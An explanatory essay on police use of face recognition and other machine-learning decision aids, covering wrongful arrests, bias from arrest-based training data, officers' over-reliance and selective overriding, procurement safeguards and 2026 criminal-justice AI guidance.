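Police face recognition searches often don't use a match threshold. NIST explains that police have historically set their systems to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low the scores. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to an innocent person, so the false positive rate is 100% for all groups.

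Most of the known victims are Black. The usual explanation, unequal error rates above a threshold, can't fully account for this if there was no threshold. Who is in the database, whom police search for and how carefully they investigate also matter.

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes police putting the software's candidate in a photo lineup beside people who look less like the suspect. Witnesses then tend to pick the lookalike, and at least seven wrongful arrests followed this pattern. The witness appears to confirm the match independently but is responding to the same resemblance the software detected. The limits of human review also matter for other decision aids.

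### Rules or bans

In a later RAND study, *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) examined police use of the technology. Yeung was not an author. RAND paid for the work with gifts from its supporters and income from its operations. The team took no position on whether police should use face recognition. They found that nobody had measured its benefits and weighed them against its risks, and that its accuracy in real police work was unknown.

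Peterson and colleagues treat surveillance as a third task, separate from verification and identification, and ask what crime a search is for and what officers do with the result. Their approach is more useful for writing police rules than the 2020 scheme, which puts a search for one murder suspect in the same category as constant scanning of a crowd. In slides on the report, Peterson lists policy options including audits, technical standards, disclosure to defense lawyers and community approval.

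Supporters of regulation think measures like these can control most of the danger. The Heritage Foundation's *Addressing Legitimate Concerns About Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies* argues that innovation and policy can significantly reduce the risk of abuse, and that federal testing can help minimize bias. Detroit's experience partly supports this view. After three misidentifications and a 2024 settlement, its police adopted stricter rules, and searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Police there must now find corroborating evidence before they put a face recognition suspect in a lineup, which addresses the problem the ACLU describes. But fewer searches would lead to fewer mistakes even if each search were as risky as before.

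Rules also have to work when officers are in a hurry or already convinced they have the right person. New York's police treat a match only as a lead and require a specialist unit to review it. They still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim first described.

San Francisco and Boston banned police use of face recognition, and a police department can stop using a product without anyone halting research. CSIS's *Facial Recognition Technology* argues against bans on the grounds that stopping the technology's development would require stopping AI, but few cities have proposed stopping its development. The better argument against a ban is that it would give up the technology's benefits. Police in New Delhi, for example, used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

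Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU considers police use of face recognition dangerous and points to its higher error rates for people of color. Better software could weaken that objection, but it could not resolve the objection to surveillance itself, because a perfectly accurate network of cameras would be better at following everyone. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that police with access to enough cameras could track everyone's public movements with far less effort than today.

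The Policing Project proposes a framework for Congress that would let police use face recognition to try to identify a suspect, victim or witness from an image, subject to regulation. It would not authorize face recognition on live or recorded video for surveillance. Treating these uses differently fits the evidence better than a single rule for every use, because testing and corroboration can reduce mistaken arrests but can't give people control over whether cameras identify them as they walk past.

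Yeung and colleagues recommend safeguards rather than a ban. But opponents of crowd surveillance can cite their scheme, which ranks that use last for both accuracy and privacy. Since 2020, better software has weakened the accuracy argument more than the privacy argument.

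## Decision aids for law enforcement and the people who use them

When police treat a face recognition match as a lead, the software is a decision aid, meaning its output informs a decision that a person still makes. Other decision aids estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, or suggest where to send patrols. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026), people often discuss and govern these tools as one category, although the tools differ widely in purpose and in how much they influence human judgment. The council, a US think tank, adds that the tools' benefits have been promoted faster than shared standards for evaluating them have developed.

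Without such standards, a lot depends on how carefully each agency buys. This is the subject of *Identifying Systemic Bias in the Acquisition of Machine Learning Decision Aids*, the 2021 paper from Yeung's homeland security center at RAND. Acquisition is the process by which an agency specifies, buys, tests, deploys and maintains a tool. The researchers divide it into five steps:

1. acquisition planning
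2. solicitation and selection
3. development
4. delivery
5. deployment, maintenance and sustainment

Bias can enter the tool itself during development and deployment, but the other steps matter too. Planning involves no coding, for example, but an agency that asks for the wrong prediction at that stage will probably get a tool that makes it. The researchers conclude that an agency has to deal with bias throughout the process. They call the framework "notional", so it is best read as a way to think about purchases in general.

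### Arrests as a measure of crime

Arrest records are an obvious source of training data for a police tool, but they reflect what the police did as well as what offenders did. Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have equal populations and 100 offenses each per year. The police assign most of their 30 patrol teams to Northside, and each team makes two arrests a year, each for a different offense. Most of the arrests are therefore in Northside, even though both districts have the same number of offenses.

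| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Offenses | 100 | 100 |
| Patrol teams | 20 | 10 |
| Arrests | 40 | 20 |
| Offenses without an arrest | 60 | 80 |

A tool trained on the arrests will rate Northside twice as risky as Southside. Suppose the department then hires ten more teams and sends them all to Northside. Residents behave as before, but Northside's 30 teams now make 60 arrests while Southside's ten still make 20. After its next update, the tool rates Northside three times as risky.

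The department could instead divide all 40 teams in proportion to the scores. The ratio of arrests would then stay at two to one every year. The new data would never correct the original mistake, even though a stable ratio looks more reassuring than a runaway score.

This assumes that patrols don't deter crime and that extra teams keep finding offenses at the same rate. Neither assumption is quite true of real policing, so the escalation would be slower in practice. But the basic error was there before the tool directed any patrols.

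It harms both districts. Offenders in Northside are twice as likely to be arrested for the same conduct, and innocent residents there will probably face more stops. Victims in Southside get less protection.

Ordinary testing would miss all of this. If the vendor checks the tool against next year's arrests, the tool will look accurate, because it will have predicted twice as many arrests in Northside and police will have made twice as many there. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found the same weakness in research on tools that score people rather than places, where most tests for racial bias effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. They suggest that racial differences in how well arrests reflect offending may be a key source of bias in the tools.

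Their point complicates one of Yeung's 2018 examples, software that wrongly predicts that Black defendants will commit future crimes. A researcher has to know whether a defendant committed another crime to call the prediction wrong, but an arrest record shows only whether the police arrested the defendant again.

Northside may have more patrols because it has more crime, as a police chief might reply. If Northside had 150 offenses, a rating twice as high as Southside's would still be exaggerated, but splitting the patrols equally would give Northside's victims too little help. So the department can't fix the tool by assuming that all districts are alike. It needs an estimate of crime that depends less on where the patrols are, such as emergency calls or surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims. These measures have flaws too, since people who distrust the police may not call,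 but several that agree are much better evidence than arrests alone.

### What a buyer could ask

The questions below apply the five steps to the invented purchase. They are illustrations and not the researchers' own checklist.

| Step | Question | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition planning | Do we want to predict offenses or arrests? | The department wants fewer offenses, but its records count arrests |
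| Solicitation and selection | Can bidders show results against any measure besides arrests? | A bidder who has only arrest data can't separate crime from patrolling |
| Development | Does the tool account for the number of patrols? | Each team makes two arrests in either district, so the gap comes from the number of teams |
| Delivery | If we enter made-up records with equal offenses and unequal patrols, do the scores match? | The tool rates the heavily patrolled district higher |
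| Deployment, maintenance and sustainment | Where do the data for each update come from? | The tool is learning from arrests that its own advice helped produce |

The development question can be answered by dividing each district's arrests by its number of teams. Equal arrests per team suggest that an extra team would find about as many offenses in Southside as in Northside, though this isn't proof, because teams in different districts may pursue different kinds of crime. The planning question is the easiest to act on, because by delivery the department has spent much of its money, and a vendor who never agreed to share data or allow tests can refuse.

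The researchers recommend four general measures, and the example shows that they are not equally useful against this fault:

- **Performance tracking and disaggregated evaluation** means following a tool's results over time and reporting them separately for each group. This would expose a tool that wrongly flags 1% of one group and 5% of another. It would miss the Northside problem if the evaluators checked the results against arrests.
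- **Certification labels** on machine-learning resources could tell a buyer that a data set counts arrests, provided that the buyer understands why this matters.
- **Impact assessments** examine how a tool affects people. An assessor who asked which residents would see more patrols would have a good chance of finding the problem.
- **Continuous red-teaming** means repeatedly assigning people to make the system fail. They could run the made-up records after every update, and they might also find bias that somebody had planted.

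The researchers suggest that the Department of Homeland Security set standards for measuring bias in law enforcement tools, count all the costs of biased outcomes, and train staff in AI. Including those costs could change which tool looks cheapest. A tool that is $50,000 cheaper to buy ends up costing $50,000 more if it leads to one extra $100,000 settlement, and that figure doesn't include the harm to victims in the neglected district.

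The department seems to have been slow to set standards. Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance* describes a GAO audit published three years after the paper. The auditors found that the department was developing policies on bias from AI but had none for assessing bias across all its detection, observation and monitoring technology. The audit also covered tools that don't use AI, so it is only partial evidence about the 2021 recommendation.

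### Trusting a tool and relying on it well

According to the 2020 face recognition report, people who interpret a tool's results can add bias of their own. They can trust the tool too readily (automation bias) or reject its advice more readily for some people than for others (selective overriding).

Trust is an attitude toward a tool, and reliance is what someone does with its advice. Good reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In another invented example, a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. Three officers review the same cases.

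| Officer | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Ortiz | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 96 |
| Shaw | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 82 |

Ortiz and Shaw each accept the tool's advice 90 times, so a supervisor who tracked only how often they overrode it would think they were equally good at using it. Lee never checks anything and still does better than Shaw. Automation bias is hard to correct because accepting everything from a fairly accurate tool works well on average. But Lee's habit harms the people in the ten cases the tool gets wrong, because Lee never catches the errors. If most of those people belong to one group, Lee's decisions reproduce the software's bias.

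Telling Lee to be more skeptical could just make Lee act like Shaw. Ortiz does better because she can tell when the advice is wrong, perhaps from documents the tool never had. A reviewer who sees only the tool's output has little to check it against. A witness who picks the software's lookalike from a lineup has the same problem.

When people override a fair tool selectively, the results can be unfair. Suppose border software flags 20 of every 100 English speakers for inspection, and 20 of every 100 travelers who don't speak English. After a short conversation, officers wave through ten of the 20 flagged English speakers but only two of the 20 others, so they inspect ten English speakers and 18 people who don't speak English. An audit of the software alone would miss this difference, because the software flagged both groups at the same rate.

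The officers may have had good reasons, since a traveler who can explain an odd itinerary may have resolved the doubt. But the others never got the same chance to explain. The agency could provide interpreters and see whether the gap closes. It could also inspect a random sample of the travelers officers had decided to wave through, to learn whether those decisions were sound. Either way, it needs to record the tool's advice, the officer's decision and the reason for any difference, because nobody can tell from the final decisions alone whether the software or the officers caused the gap.

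The officers' choices can also affect later versions of the software. If the agency trains the next version on what inspectors found, the group inspected 18 times will tend to show more violations than the group inspected ten times, even if both break the rules equally often. This is the same problem as in Northside, except that here it starts with people overriding the tool.

### Yeung on public trust

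Yeung's work with Boudreaux on trust concerns the public rather than the officers who use a tool. According to RAND, their survey asked about risk-assessment technology, face recognition, license plate readers and phone location data. Boudreaux and colleagues found that many respondents had no strong opinion about government use of face recognition. In a 2024 newspaper article republished by RAND, Yeung and Boudreaux call such people "swing" Americans and argue that agencies could win their confidence by explaining how and why they use a technology.

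The safeguards in the survey included public notice, regular audits for accuracy and unequal effects, and alternatives for people who don't want to deal with the technology. Respondents wanted safeguards suited to the setting. An open border and a dense city, for example, might need different ones.

The public may trust a tool even when officers rely on it badly. People may accept it because they hear that an officer reviews every result, without knowing that the officer is like Lee. Yeung and Boudreaux give a real example of a safeguard that works unevenly. Travelers can opt out of face recognition at airport security, but some, including a US senator, reported that nobody had made them aware of this. Yeung and Boudreaux expect such inconsistency to cause confusion and probably mistrust. An agency that advertises human review has a similar reason to check that the review works.

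### Would people do better without the software?

An agency could leave decisions entirely to people if reviewers can't reliably correct a biased tool, but Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023) argue against this for military personnel decisions such as promotions. In *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, they accept that algorithms can introduce bias but say the military can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet fairness goals. Yeung was not an author of this RAND report, though his former colleague Osoba was.

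The best argument for their view is that software can be made to repeat a decision. An auditor can submit the same candidate's file twice, changing only the sex, and see whether the score changes. A promotion board would remember the first file, and its members may not know why they decided as they did.

Cabreros and colleagues built software for such audits that also lets users adjust an algorithm and see the trade-offs. They demonstrated it on a hypothetical promotion algorithm because the Department of Defense was not then relying on machine learning to manage personnel. So they base their preference for algorithms on an argument about what an audit can do, not on a comparison of real promotions made with and without software.

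They also warn that an algorithm generally can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. Two of the department's principles are that promotion should depend on merit and that the military should represent the country's demographics. Suppose there are 90 promotions for 100 urban and 100 rural candidates, and that 60 of the urban candidates and 30 of the rural ones would do the new job well:

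- promoting on merit: 60 urban and 30 rural candidates, with no mistakes
- promoting equal shares: 45 urban and 45 rural candidates, with 15 strong urban candidates passed over and 15 weaker rural ones promoted

Equal shares reduce correct decisions from all 200 to 170. No programmer can say which principle should take priority. Cabreros and colleagues therefore recommend that the department state its goals more specifically, since developers can't turn a vague commitment to equity into mathematics.

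Their case for software is weaker in policing. The invented promotion example assumes that someone knows who would do the job well. Real performance ratings may be biased, and arrests are a particularly poor guide to who commits crimes. An auditor who relied on arrests could certify the Northside tool as fair. An audit of the software also doesn't cover what officers do with its advice.

But removing the software would probably not have helped Northside much. People had stationed twice as many teams there before the department bought it, and those teams would probably have stayed without it. Cabreros and colleagues are right that a written rule is easier to examine than a habit. That is a good reason for a police department to record and audit decisions, including those officers make unaided, but a much weaker reason to buy a tool.

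### The 2026 guidance for criminal justice agencies

The most detailed recent advice is in *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, which a Council on Criminal Justice task force published in 2026. Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, chairs the task force, whose members include police executives, AI developers, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. RAND is the task force's research partner, so any agreement between its advice and the 2021 paper is not fully independent.

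Like the 2021 researchers, the task force divides the work into five parts, but the parts differ. An agency defines its problem and checks its readiness, classifies the tool, negotiates the purchase, starts using the tool, and then monitors it. The task force encourages documented approval at the end of each phase. Its process has no separate phases for development and delivery, which suits a small police department that buys finished products better than a federal agency that commissions its own.

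Classification gives the agency a clear point at which to reject a tool. The agency first screens out prohibited uses, then rates the tool's risk and opportunity as either low or substantial. Together, the two ratings determine whether the agency should deploy the tool normally, add safeguards, evaluate it further or avoid it. The task force also tells agencies to consider whether a change of policy, more training or more resources would solve the problem better. In the invented city, moving five teams from Northside to Southside would equalize the patrols without any software.

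The procurement advice deals with the vendor who refuses to cooperate after the sale. Before acquiring any system, the agency should have a contract that covers:

- enforceable performance standards
- rights over data
- fairness requirements
- the ability to audit the system
- the right to terminate

The task force wants tools to be independently validated, rather than accepted on vendors' claims, and formally reassessed at least once a year. Independent validation would not be enough for the Northside tool, because an outside expert who tested it against arrests would get the same flattering result as the vendor. The contract would also need to specify how crime is measured, as well as the required accuracy.

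The task force's definition of meaningful human oversight requires access to information, enough time, training, authority to override the tool, documentation and accountability. An agency can check some of these before buying a tool. For example, if a tool will send an officer 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift, the officer has two minutes for each if they take no breaks, which may be enough to compare two photos but not to read a case file.

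These conditions would help Lee and give Ortiz what she needs. They might not stop Shaw, who could still override the wrong cases even with time, training and full authority. Documentation is therefore the most important condition, because it lets a supervisor compare overrides with what turned out to be true and see whether officers treat some groups differently.

The task force acknowledges that smaller agencies may lack the expertise for all of this work and raises the possibility of shared review bodies or lists of approved vendors. It also lets agencies adapt the framework to their own capacity. This flexibility makes the advice easier to adopt, but it could also let a department skip the expensive parts.

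Officers can now use some tools without the department making a purchase that it could review. Staff use general-purpose chatbots on case-related work, often informally and without contractual protections, and the provider may change the model at any time. An officer who asks a chatbot to summarize a suspect's file may be using a decision aid that nobody at the department planned, selected or tested. The five steps of the 2021 paper barely apply to such a tool. The task force recommends that agencies write a policy for this kind of use, which at least gives supervisors a rule to enforce.
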